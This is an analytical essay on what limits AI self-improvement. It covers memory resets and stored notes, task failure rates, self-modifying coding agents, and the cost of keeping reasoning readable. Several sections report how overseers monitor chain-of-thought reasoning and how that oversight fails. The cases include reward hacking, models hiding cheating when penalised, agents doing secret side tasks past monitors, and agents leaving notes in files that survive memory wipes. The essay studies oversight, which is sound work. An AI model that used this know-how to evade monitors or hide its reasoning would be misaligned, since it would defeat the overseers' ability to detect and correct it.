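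A company can easily protect a system's weights by keeping copies, as it does with checkpoints during training. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that developers can often restore a digital system from a snapshot. Robots are harder to restore because reinstalling the software does not repair a worn gripper.

Systems lose their working context far more often. It disappears at the end of every session, and a long task can fill the context window before then. Anthropic distinguishes three ways to deal with this. Compaction replaces the earlier context with a summary, so the agent loses any detail the summary leaves out. Clearing tool results deletes old output, such as the contents of a file, which the agent can often fetch again. Memory stores information in files outside the window, where a later session can read it.

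Those files survive until someone deletes them. Code and experiment logs are even less likely to be lost, because the company's staff and other agents also rely on them. If an agent finds a better training method and adds it to the company's code, the method stays in the code even after the agent's memory of the discovery is erased.

Some know-how may not reach a successor. A new model can read the old model's notes, but it has different weights. If developers had fine-tuned the old model on its own work, they would have to repeat that training to give the new one the same benefit. They could instead train the new model on text the old one wrote, though the output of models trained this way can become less varied over several generations.

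Luo and colleagues are especially interested in "repair knowledge", their term for an understanding of why earlier fixes worked. A system that lost only this knowledge would do its tasks as well as before but be worse at finding the next improvement.

### Can learning keep up with the losses?

Two simple models, offered here as illustrations, show how resets could limit self-improvement. Suppose a system has an amount K of useful knowledge. A fraction ρ (rho) survives each reset, and the system then learns an amount g before the next one:

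K_next = ρ · K + g

Knowledge stops growing once each round's learning only replaces what the reset erased, which happens when (1 − ρ) · K = g, or

K = g / (1 − ρ)

If 90% survives each round and the system learns one unit per round, K levels off at 10 units. Learning twice as fast raises that limit to 20, and so does halving the loss so that 95% survives.

In research, knowledge also helps people and machines learn more. Suppose the gain in each round is a fraction γ (gamma) of what the system already knows:

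K_next = ρ · (1 + γ) · K

Knowledge, K, now has no ceiling, but it grows only if ρ(1 + γ) is greater than 1. If 80% survives each reset, the system has to gain more than 25% per round to make progress. With gains of 30%, knowledge grows by only 4% per round and takes about 18 rounds to double. Without resets, it would double in less than three rounds.

In both models, a reset is assumed to erase old and new knowledge alike. That might be true of an agent that keeps everything in one memory file. At a research company, though, most older results are already in the code, the logs or the weights, so a reset mainly destroys recent work. The difference matters for growth. If each round adds 25% to existing knowledge and a reset erases only a fifth of that gain, knowledge still grows by 20% per round, but if the reset erases a fifth of all knowledge, there is no growth.

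### Passing work between sessions

Saving results outside the context raises ρ. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a long task to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. At the time, Anthropic considered steady progress across many context windows an unsolved problem.

A summary of that post, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, lists some of the failures. Agents tried to do too much at once and ran out of context with the code half-written and undocumented. Later sessions sometimes saw that earlier ones had made progress and wrongly concluded that the project was finished. Agents therefore need to save their work in small steps and note both what they have finished and what remains.

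Anthropic later designed a more structured system whose runs sometimes lasted up to four hours. Artem Bredikhin, quoted in InfoQ (2026), calls every new context window "amnesia". He credits the improvement to a structured list of features, compulsory tests, frequent saving, and a script that ensures each session starts with a working program.

Saved knowledge raises ρ only if the next session uses it. If an agent records 90% of what matters and its successor uses 90% of that, ρ is about 0.81. The share that the successor uses may be much lower in practice. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports that agents with the correct fact in their context still failed to act on it in 45–53% of cases. If half the saved knowledge had no effect, ρ could not exceed 0.5, and proportional gains would have to be more than 100% per round. The reported failure rates come from a pilot with GPT-4.1 mini, a small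 and fairly old model, so current systems may well do better.

An agent also needs time to catch up at the start of each session. If it spends the first 20 minutes reading notes, it has 92% of a four-hour session left for research, but only 67% of a one-hour session. In the model with a constant gain, catching up for 20 minutes in every four hours would lower the ceiling from 10 units to 9.2. Reading for 40 minutes would leave even less time for research, but if the fuller notes raised ρ from 0.9 to 0.95, the ceiling would rise to about 17 units.

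### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

An agent might do better or worse in a fresh session than in one that has been running for hours. Researchers have tried to find out which by comparing agents' success on short and long tasks.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a simple model fitted METR's data on software and research tasks reasonably well. In this model, the agent has the same chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task, so doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

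This model also predicts that the longest task an agent can do with 80% success is about a third as long as the longest it can do with 50% success. For 99% success, the fraction is about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about a quarter.

Statisticians call a constant failure rate "memoryless" because the risk of failure in the next minute does not depend on how many minutes have passed. The term describes the risk, not the agent's memory, so an agent with a constant failure rate would still lose everything it had not saved if a reset erased its context.

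Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps, all of which have to succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. If so, saving verified work is very valuable. An agent with a half-life of one hour has a 1 in 256 chance of completing an eight-hour task without a failure. If failures can't be detected until the end, it would need 256 attempts on average, or 2,048 hours of work. If a reliable test follows each hour and the agent can retry from the last good version, it would need an average of two attempts at each one-hour stage, or 16 hours of work in total. Many research tasks have no such test, though.

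People seemed to do better than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded at about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. They may have been better at correcting their mistakes. The people tested also varied in ability, which could produce the same pattern.

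In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord largely gave up the assumption that an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve with an extra parameter, k, which is 1 if the risk is constant, below 1 if it falls and above 1 if it rises. He estimated k at about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. It was significantly below 1 for every model, which convinced Ord that the risk falls as an agent gets further into a task.

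That conclusion now looks doubtful. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curves. For example, suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the other half. It would succeed at 55% of one-hour tasks and 38% of two-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant risk of failure, it would succeed at only 30% of two-hour tasks (55% squared). The risk would therefore appear to fall during a task, even though it is constant in every one, because the agent still succeeds at many of the easy tasks when they are long.

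Zhao therefore looked at repeated runs of the same task. If the risk is constant, an agent should succeed twice in a row at one-hour tasks about as often as it succeeds once at two-hour tasks. If the risk falls, double successes should be rarer. No model in METR's data showed clear evidence of a falling risk. In an earlier release of the data, five frontier models had so many double successes that the risk seemed to rise, but in a later release this depended on where the human times came from. The test also assumes, among other things, that repeated runs are independent. Even a clear result might mean only that human time is a loose measure of difficulty. Experimenters would need to vary the length of the same task to find out.

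Whether a reset helps depends on whether the agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a session. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour and a two-hour task that divides neatly into halves, with perfect notes passed between them. Two fresh one-hour sessions would both succeed 25% of the time. One long session would do equally well if the risk is constant. If the risk falls as in Hamilton's fit, with k at 0.6, the long session would succeed 35% of the time, so a reset would do harm. If the risk rises, with k at 1.5, the long session would succeed only 14% of the time, so a reset would help.

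Developers already clear some context deliberately. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* recommends removing old material once it becomes irrelevant. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 2.8% higher on BrowseComp, a test of web research, when it could hand parts of a task to copies with fresh context windows.

### How much does stored memory help?

*AstroMemBench* (2026), a test of AI agents for spacecraft, provides the most direct evidence on resets. Two memory systems raised an agent's score by only 4.4 and 5.5 points while the original session was still running and the complete history was visible, but by 54.6 and 38.3 points after a restart. The gap between the two systems grew from about one point to 16, so the way a system stores and retrieves its notes matters much more after a reset.

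*AI YOU Town* (2026) measured the loss on 300 questions about long conversations, many of which needed information from several earlier sessions. Removing all memory cut GPT-5.4's score from 0.628 to 0.417. Remembering a conversation is easier than continuing a research project, so this drop is only a rough guide to what a research agent would lose.

Memory can also help when there has been no reset. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) used a second agent to keep notes and decide when to remind the first agent. The reminders helped when they brought back information the first agent had seen but was no longer using, although the benefit varied by type of task.

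*Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) points out that a test made of unrelated questions cannot measure the value of memory, because nothing learned from one question helps with the next. If such a test shows a benefit, an error in the experiment is the more likely cause. The researchers found four such errors in a test of this kind that they had run themselves.

An agent with bad notes can do worse than one with none. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a repair rule learned from one kind of programming error can end up in the instructions for another kind. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) studies agents that repeat errors preserved in their memory, and tests an alternative in which the agent keeps records of past attempts but writes new, temporary guidance from them each time. A high ρ is therefore useful only if most of the surviving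 knowledge is correct.

Memory has also helped agents post-train other AI models, a task closer to self-improvement. According to Turing Post, researchers from Tsinghua University and elsewhere gave agents memory, skills and feedback, which raised the average score of the models those agents trained on HumanEval, a coding test, from 41.4% to 62.8%. But it did not make the agents more likely to abandon a training strategy that was not working.

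### What if a system keeps only its latest version?

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own tools and instructions while the underlying model stays fixed. In each round, an agent from an archive studies its past test results, proposes a change and edits its own code. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive. The system is more likely to select better agents for further changes, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

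Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, ran this process for 80 rounds and compared it with simpler versions. They used SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix problems in real software, and Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several languages:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |
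| Archive, but always building on the best agent | 39.7% | 30% |
| Archive, but the agent making the changes never improves | 39% | 28% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress because it had to build each change on the last, even when the last had made it worse. The archive let it return to older versions, including some that had looked unpromising. Its best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents.

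The experiment shows that losing only the history can stop progress. It does not show what a complete wipe would do, because the system without an archive kept its current code.

The improvements could also carry over to a different model. The best agent's tools and instructions, developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench from 19% to 59.5%. On Polyglot, a similar transfer to the same model raised its score by only about one point. A successor can use know-how written as code, but how much it benefits may depend heavily on the task.

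In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) went further by letting agents rewrite the procedure they use to find improvements. Some of the agents built their own memory. In one run, an agent working on predicting which research papers a conference would accept recorded that version 55 was the most accurate but rejected too many papers, that version 64 was better balanced, and that it should try to combine them.

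The researchers then moved these agents to a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. With their improvement procedures held fixed, the experienced agents reached a score of 0.630 after 50 rounds, while agents starting from scratch stayed at zero. Some of that gap was trivial, because the agents starting from scratch did not give their answers in the required format. When both groups could keep improving their procedures for 200 rounds, the experienced agents scored 0.640 and the others 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant.

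In that experiment, wiping the agents' know-how would have delayed progress but made little difference by the end. Relearning would probably take much longer if each round were a three-month training run rather than a quick edit to a program.

### Do AI systems need to learn on the job?

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) says he thinks forgetting is a major reason why AI is less useful than its test scores suggest. He calls continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, "a huge bottleneck". He had spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast and found it hard to get humanlike work out of them. Unlike an employee, a model with fixed weights does not gradually learn what the user wants.

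He made a related point six months later, in an essay copied in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). AI companies were spending heavily to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or Excel. He argued that this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that if they won't, AI that can do everything people can is not close.

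The blogger thezvi replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that he was less sceptical about many of these points. Events since then support a narrower version of Patel's claim. Lack of continual learning may still limit what AI can do without help, but it evidently did not stop models with fixed weights from becoming very useful in AI research. Claude, for example, already writes most of Anthropic's code.

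An agent can also learn without changing its weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave agents an external memory for storing feedback and corrections. For Mistral Large, this raised the success rate to 2.6 times that of a system with a fixed set of documents. Agents with the memory also solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. The stored lessons remained useful when the researchers gave them to a different model.

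Thousands of copies of an AI can use the same memory, an advantage that a person does not have. Suppose a thousand copies each learn one useful thing a day. If a tenth of those lessons are new and relevant to the others, each copy gains access to a hundred lessons a day instead of one. A company would also lose very little if one copy's context disappeared. But if the shared memory contained a mistake, all the copies might repeat it.

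Patel accepts that copies could pool what they learn, and he expects agents to bring back lessons from their work for a central model to absorb. He also expects continual learning to improve gradually, perhaps taking another five to ten years to reach a human level, so he doubts that the first company to make progress would pull far ahead of its rivals.

Self-improvement may need continual learning less than office work does, because the company trains a new model in each round anyway and can put what it learned in the previous round into the training data or methods. Within a round, agents can rely on notes. The main limitation is that some lessons, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running, are hard to write down, and agents can learn these only when their weights change. Notes and training can also be combined, and *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) suggests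 that reinforcement learning could improve how agents use stored experience.

### Wiping memory on purpose

An overseer might erase an agent's memory to stop it from carrying a harmful plan or an attacker's instructions into the next session. The effect on self-improvement would depend mainly on which layers the overseer erased.

Erasing only the working context would slow research little, since developers already do this and notes make up for much of the loss. Suppose a company also erased its agents' notes once a day but left the code and logs intact. If each agent then needed three hours to work out what it had been doing, it would lose an eighth of the day, and research would slow by at most that much. The slowdown would be smaller if the agents kept their work organised enough to catch up quickly. If some of the notes were wrong, erasing them might save time.

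More would be lost in work that leaves few traces in code, such as a long mathematical argument or an investigation with many dead ends. An agent that could not finish such work within a day might never finish it. Copies of the agent would also have to relearn what other copies had already learned. But a training run already under way would continue as before, and the next model would still be more capable.

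A wipe would slow self-improvement much more if it erased the weights, code or experiment logs. If a training run took 90 days, a company that deleted its newest model would lose roughly 90 days, because it could retrain the model without rediscovering the ideas behind it. If it deleted the code and logs too, it might have to repeat years of research, though its staff would remember some of the results. A company is unlikely to delete the code and logs voluntarily, since its staff also use them.

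Erasing an agent's notes would not remove a harmful tendency from its weights, so every new session would start with the same tendency. The agent could also leave information for later sessions in code or other files that survive the wipe. To prevent this, an overseer would have to inspect those files or restrict what the agent could write to them.

Wiping can also make oversight harder. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, for example, records every change and the version it came from. If a company erased such records, investigators might not be able to tell when a problem began or which later versions inherited it. The company could avoid this by keeping a copy for overseers that the agents cannot read.

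## Does keeping a system's reasoning readable limit its capability?

Records of what an agent did are more useful to overseers if they also show why it did it, and a chain of thought can show this in ordinary language. But text may be a slow medium for a machine to think in, and may carry little information at a time. If so, a company that requires readable reasoning gives up some capability, and its research goes more slowly.

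### Why overseers can read it

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's written reasoning often contains real working. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, each passing its results up to the next. While working on one word, the model can use what lower layers calculated for earlier words. But a result from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only as a written word.

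When a calculation takes more successive steps than a language model has layers, the model has to do part of it in text. It uses its chain of thought as working memory, much as a person writes down intermediate results when multiplying large numbers. People can usually follow the text because the model learned to write from human writing.

Korbak and colleagues think many of the most serious harms, such as sabotage that avoids detection, would require long planning, so some of the plan would have to appear in the model's written reasoning. On easier tasks, a model may still write down what it is doing, but only out of habit, so overseers can rely less on what it writes.

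The chain of thought can also leave out or misstate what led to an answer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes a test that adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours answer D. If a model picks D far more often with the hint than without it, the hint must have influenced many of its answers. Yet the chain of thought may never mention the professor. Monitoring can also fail because a model deliberately hides what it is doing.

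Developers could accidentally lose the ability to read a system's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that with much more reinforcement learning, the text could drift from ordinary language, because the training rewards correct answers whether or not anyone can follow the reasoning. Rewarding short reasoning could remove steps that a reader needs. New kinds of model might be able to reason without writing anything down.

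Models' written reasoning has remained fairly clear so far. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used an AI grader to check whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored highly on these checks when answering questions from difficult benchmarks. The test measures what models write by default, so it provides little evidence about a model that is trying to mislead its readers.

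### How much can text carry?

Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information. Inside the model, a vector of 8,192 numbers with 16 bits each can hold about 131,000 bits, almost 8,000 times as much.

A model may lose less of its work when it writes a token than this suggests, because a vector's capacity is not the same as the usable information in it. The model can use only the distinctions that its layers have learned to recognise, so many slightly different vectors may have the same effect on it. Similarly, a photograph of a typed page takes up far more storage than the words on it, but usually gives the reader little more information.

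The model also keeps many of its earlier vectors and can look back at them. Only results that have to return to the bottom layers must pass through text, and the model can write as much text as it needs. About 7,900 tokens have the same capacity as the vector, and a model may write twice that many on one hard mathematics problem. Only experiments can show how much capability a model loses by writing its reasoning down.

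### Reasoning without text

Latent reasoning is reasoning a model does in its internal numbers without writing it as text. In one design, the model feeds the vector from its top layer back into the bottom layer as the next input. Another design, the looped transformer, sends each token through the same block of layers several times before the model writes the next token.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, assumed that a leading company would start feeding vectors back this way in 2027. In the scenario, this helps turn the company's models into superhuman programmers, but people can no longer easily read the models' thoughts.

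The gains in real experiments have been more modest. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) tested a model with three billion weights on school mathematics problems. Latent reasoning was about as accurate as written reasoning, and the model finished reasoning 6.9 times as fast. Earlier methods had matched written reasoning only in much smaller models. According to the paper, latent reasoning without suitable guidance can drift from meaningful calculation and make training unstable at larger scale.

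Some designs combine reasoning in vectors with reasoning in text. In *LaTER* (2026), a model explores a problem in vectors, then writes out its reasoning to check the answer. On problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition, this cut token use from 15,730 to 10,661 without any new training. Accuracy rose from 70.0% to 73.3%, or one more correct answer in 30. With training, accuracy reached 80.0%. According to the paper, replacing written steps entirely can hurt performance on tasks that need careful symbolic checking.

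Each extra pass through a looped model takes more computing, in both training and use. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) found that looped models are worse than ordinary models with the same training budget at predicting text and recalling facts, but match or beat them at reasoning. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) found that a looped model reasoned as well as an ordinary model about twice its size. Both models used the same amount of computing in training, so looping mainly saved the memory needed to hold the weights.

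Extra passes also seem to stop helping fairly soon. *Parcae* (2026) found that the gains from adding loops when the model is in use levelled off. In *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), one extra pass worked best, and the drawbacks of any more were at least 30 times as large as the gains. Looping and written reasoning together improved that model by more than the sum of their separate effects. A company might therefore get much of the benefit of looping while its models still write out most of their reasoning.

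Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …* that OpenAI has used looping in part of its Astra model. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning readable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports were true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry.

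Kokotajlo's main worry was that other companies might go further. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications. It might, for example, limit how many successive calculations a model can do before it has to write something down.

### What would a company give up?

The growth equation gives a rough estimate of how much keeping reasoning readable could slow progress. Suppose latent reasoning halved the computing that research agents need, and that agents use a fifth of a company's research computing. A company that kept written reasoning would then need 11% more computing to do the same research. With λ at 0.5, the same progress would take about 5% longer. If agents used four-fifths of the computing, it would take 29% longer, so written reasoning could slow progress much more as AI takes over the research.

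Latent reasoning could also shorten each round. If agents spend ten days of a 100-day round writing out their reasoning, thinking 6.9 times as fast would save about eight and a half days.

Neither effect changes r, the returns to research. Latent reasoning could change r if its advantage grew as models improved, or if models could not do some kinds of research without it. The levelling off in the looping experiments is some evidence against a growing advantage, but the experiments are small compared with the training of leading models.

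### Measuring monitorability

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI ran the largest published study of monitorability, which OpenAI summarised in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In each of the study's 13 evaluations, a model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did.

Some of the evaluations add something to the task, such as a hint, and test whether the monitor can detect its influence on the answer. Others use mathematics problems that can be solved only with certain theorems, and the monitor looks for one of those theorems in the reasoning. A third kind gives the model an impossible programming task. If its code passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should detect that.

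The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work scores 0.76. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading if the model rarely cheated, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right almost every time.

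Monitors did much better with only the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and final answers. They also did better when models reasoned for longer. In two large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early and then stayed fairly steady, apart from a clear dip in the middle of one run. Guan and colleagues used only OpenAI models as monitors, which may have favoured OpenAI's models in comparisons with others.

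To test the effect of size, the researchers trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied by up to about a hundredfold. A larger model does more calculation per token, so it may need to write less to reach the same answer. At the same level of capability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was often easier to monitor than a larger one.

The smaller model needs more computing power to reach that level. If the company instead used the extra computing power for longer reasoning by the large model, it would get slightly more capability but much less monitorability. OpenAI calls both the extra computing power and the lost capability a "monitorability tax". It describes the lost capability as small. The amount of extra computing power depends on which models and levels of reasoning a company compares.

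If the tax were 50% more computing for agents that use a fifth of the research budget, progress would take about 5% longer with λ at 0.5. But the true figure for research agents could be quite different, because OpenAI trained each size of model only once and measured capability on mathematics, science and coding questions rather than long research projects. It also left out the extra time that longer reasoning takes.

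Asking a model follow-up questions may reduce the extra computing needed for monitoring, because the questions are needed only when someone wants a closer look. The researchers asked models, for instance, whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way, then showed the monitor the reasoning behind the reply. This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

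In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR gave each agent a main task, such as a programming exercise, and a secret side task. It then tested whether a monitor that knew only about the main task could tell if the agent was doing anything else. METR set the monitor's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of runs in which the agent did only the main task.

When GPT-5 succeeded at the side task, monitors caught it 52% of the time if they couldn't see its reasoning and 80% if they could. The gain is 28 percentage points, although METR reports more than 50 in its summary of the work. Seeing the reasoning made less difference with Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because monitors saw only a summary of it, or because they already caught that model very often without it.

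When monitors could not see the reasoning, agents more capable than their monitors tended to go undetected more often. This could be a problem for self-improvement, because the best available monitor for a new model may be an older, weaker one. But METR used only a few tasks, and nobody had trained the agents to conceal their work, so the catch rates may not hold for other agents.

### Finding faults by reading

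Readable reasoning can also save time. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues looked for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its training scores it. They found that reading the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3-mini could be far more effective for detecting this than watching only its actions and outputs. GPT-4o, a weaker model, was able to do the monitoring.

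Korbak and colleagues point out that a model's chain of thought can also show that it had memorised the answers to a test, or that it failed because of a software bug. Without that information, researchers might build on a method that only seemed to work, or abandon a good one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an American think tank, told Kahn that chains of thought were also among the few ways to reconstruct what OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

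Suppose written reasoning adds three days to a reinforcement learning run, but lets developers catch a faulty reward that would otherwise waste 30 days. Written reasoning would save time on average if more than one run in ten had such a fault. Automated monitors can read the text while the run continues, though any human review adds time.

### Why companies keep graders from seeing it

If a developer penalises a model in training for thoughts about cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by changing what it writes while continuing to cheat. The developer then loses the evidence that a monitor could have used to detect the cheating.

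OpenAI tries to reward only the results of a model's reasoning. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that this gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its chain of thought. The company hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to avoid pressure to make the text look better, and secondarily to make the model harder for rivals to copy.

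Guan and colleagues tested what happens when training breaks this rule. They rewarded one model for reasoning that would make its later actions hard to predict. Its chains of thought became much shorter, and its monitorability fell sharply. They penalised another model for mentioning three topics, and its monitorability fell noticeably in only one of the 13 evaluations. A narrow mistake in training might therefore do limited damage, though those topics rarely came up in the training tasks.

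Even when graders see only the final answer, training a model to give answers that score well can change its reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Korbak and colleagues add that even using a monitor to find and repair faulty training tasks could, over several runs, lead developers to favour models whose cheating the monitor misses.

The rule also prevents developers from grading each step of a model's reasoning, which could be a useful way to train. If a grader sees only the answer, a model gets full credit when two errors happen to cancel out, and none when it makes one slip at the end of a good argument. Grading each step would give more precise feedback, which could be especially valuable in research, where it may take months to find out whether an idea was right.

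Korbak and colleagues think grading the reasoning might also make models safer and help people supervise work whose results are hard to judge. They suggest a developer could reasonably accept slightly less monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in a model's behaviour. They also say researchers do not yet understand how much training pressure the chain of thought can take before it stops being informative.

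### Why is Astra harder to monitor?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models. Astra's reasoning was shorter than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and sometimes almost absent. It often left out the evidence a monitor needed.

Much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, but some remained. In one test, a patient's opinion about the diagnosis influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, while monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra.

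Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, cited in the system card, suggest that the length of the tasks Astra can do without writing any reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture, including looping, do not explain why Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. It is also fairly confident that graders put no significant direct pressure on the text. These are OpenAI's judgements of its own model, and the statement about architecture does not directly address why Astra's reasoning is shorter.

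Pachocki gives three reasons for the broader decline. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them much smarter even without writing out their reasoning.

If he is right, readable reasoning could become less informative at companies that never adopt latent reasoning. The monitorability tax might also rise, because a company would have to use longer reasoning or smaller models to get back the same level of oversight.

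Losing that oversight could itself slow self-improvement. Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It is studying both monitors that read a model's internal activity directly and "confessions", in which a model reports its own misbehaviour.

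If such methods work, companies could use latent reasoning with less loss of oversight. Otherwise, an efficient but unreadable design may save no time. For example, a design that made research 5% faster would save about two and a half weeks a year, and a single three-week pause to check whether it was safe would cancel that gain.

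## How much does waiting for human review slow each round?

An agent's chain of thought, code and results help overseers only if a person or a program reads them. Each human review takes time, and people can review only so much in a day.

If human review takes 20 days of a 100-day round and AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the other 80 days shrink to eight and the round takes 28 days. The round is then about 3.6 times as fast as before, and review takes up 71% of it. By Amdahl's law, the round can never be more than five times as fast while review still takes 20 days. Halving the review time would cut the round from 28 days to 18, whereas making everything else ten times faster again would only cut it to 20.8.

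A company can avoid some of the waiting by letting agents keep working during review. Suppose each step of a project takes an agent one day, each review takes two more, and reviewers reject one step in ten. If the agent waits for approval every time, an accepted step takes 3.3 days on average. If it continues, and discards whatever it built on a rejected step, an accepted step takes 1.3 days. Continuing wastes some computing power but saves time at any rejection rate. This is reasonable for a draft analysis, but makes no sense when reviewers are supposed to prevent something harmful, such as an agent gaining internet access, because the agent will have acted before anyone can object.

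More than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention along the way, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). An intervention might take five minutes, but the wait for it could be much longer. If staff are available eight hours a day and an agent gets stuck at a random time, it waits 5.3 hours on average, which would nearly double the length of a six-hour task. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that intervention rates don't show whether the person who stepped in understood the work or only saw that it had failed and asked the agent to try again.

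### When agents outpace reviewers

A queue can become slow before reviewers reach their limit. In a standard model, changes arrive at random and some take longer to review than others. The average time from submission to approval is then

1 / (m − n) days

where m is the number of changes that reviewers can clear per day and n is the number that agents submit. Suppose reviewers can clear 100 a day. If agents submit 50, approval takes about ten minutes of an eight-hour working day. At 90 it takes 48 minutes, and at 99 it takes the whole day. A team that seems to be coping can therefore fall behind after a small rise in output.

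Above 100 changes a day, the formula no longer applies because the queue never stops growing. At 110 a day, 1,000 changes are waiting after 100 days, and a new one waits ten days. At 200 a day, the queue gets that long in ten days. Few companies would let the queue keep growing for long.

### What one software company did

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague usually reviews before it goes into the product. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

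The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and allowed for changes among colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The study did not randomly assign developers to use AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

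For the company as a whole, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. Pull requests also got longer. The median went from 35 to 61 lines. Review changed a great deal:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
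| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

Careful review also got slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with human comments took more than about 63 hours from first commit to final decision. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. After adjusting for size, pull requests the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to a decision than others by the same author in the same month.

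The company therefore met its target largely by letting the share of pull requests reviewed by humans fall. If 39% of pull requests received comments at first, and 21% of 3.1 times as many did at the end, the number with comments rose to about 1.7 times its starting level. By this rough calculation, if the company had kept the share at 39% and reviewers had done no more work than they did, it could have handled only 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, instead of 3.1 times.

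Lighter review did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers did not do a disproportionate amount of bug fixing in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. But He et al. warn that these measures miss many defects, as well as code that becomes hard to maintain. The data also come from a single company, whose products are much easier to check than a new way of training a model.

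### Is the same thing happening in AI research?

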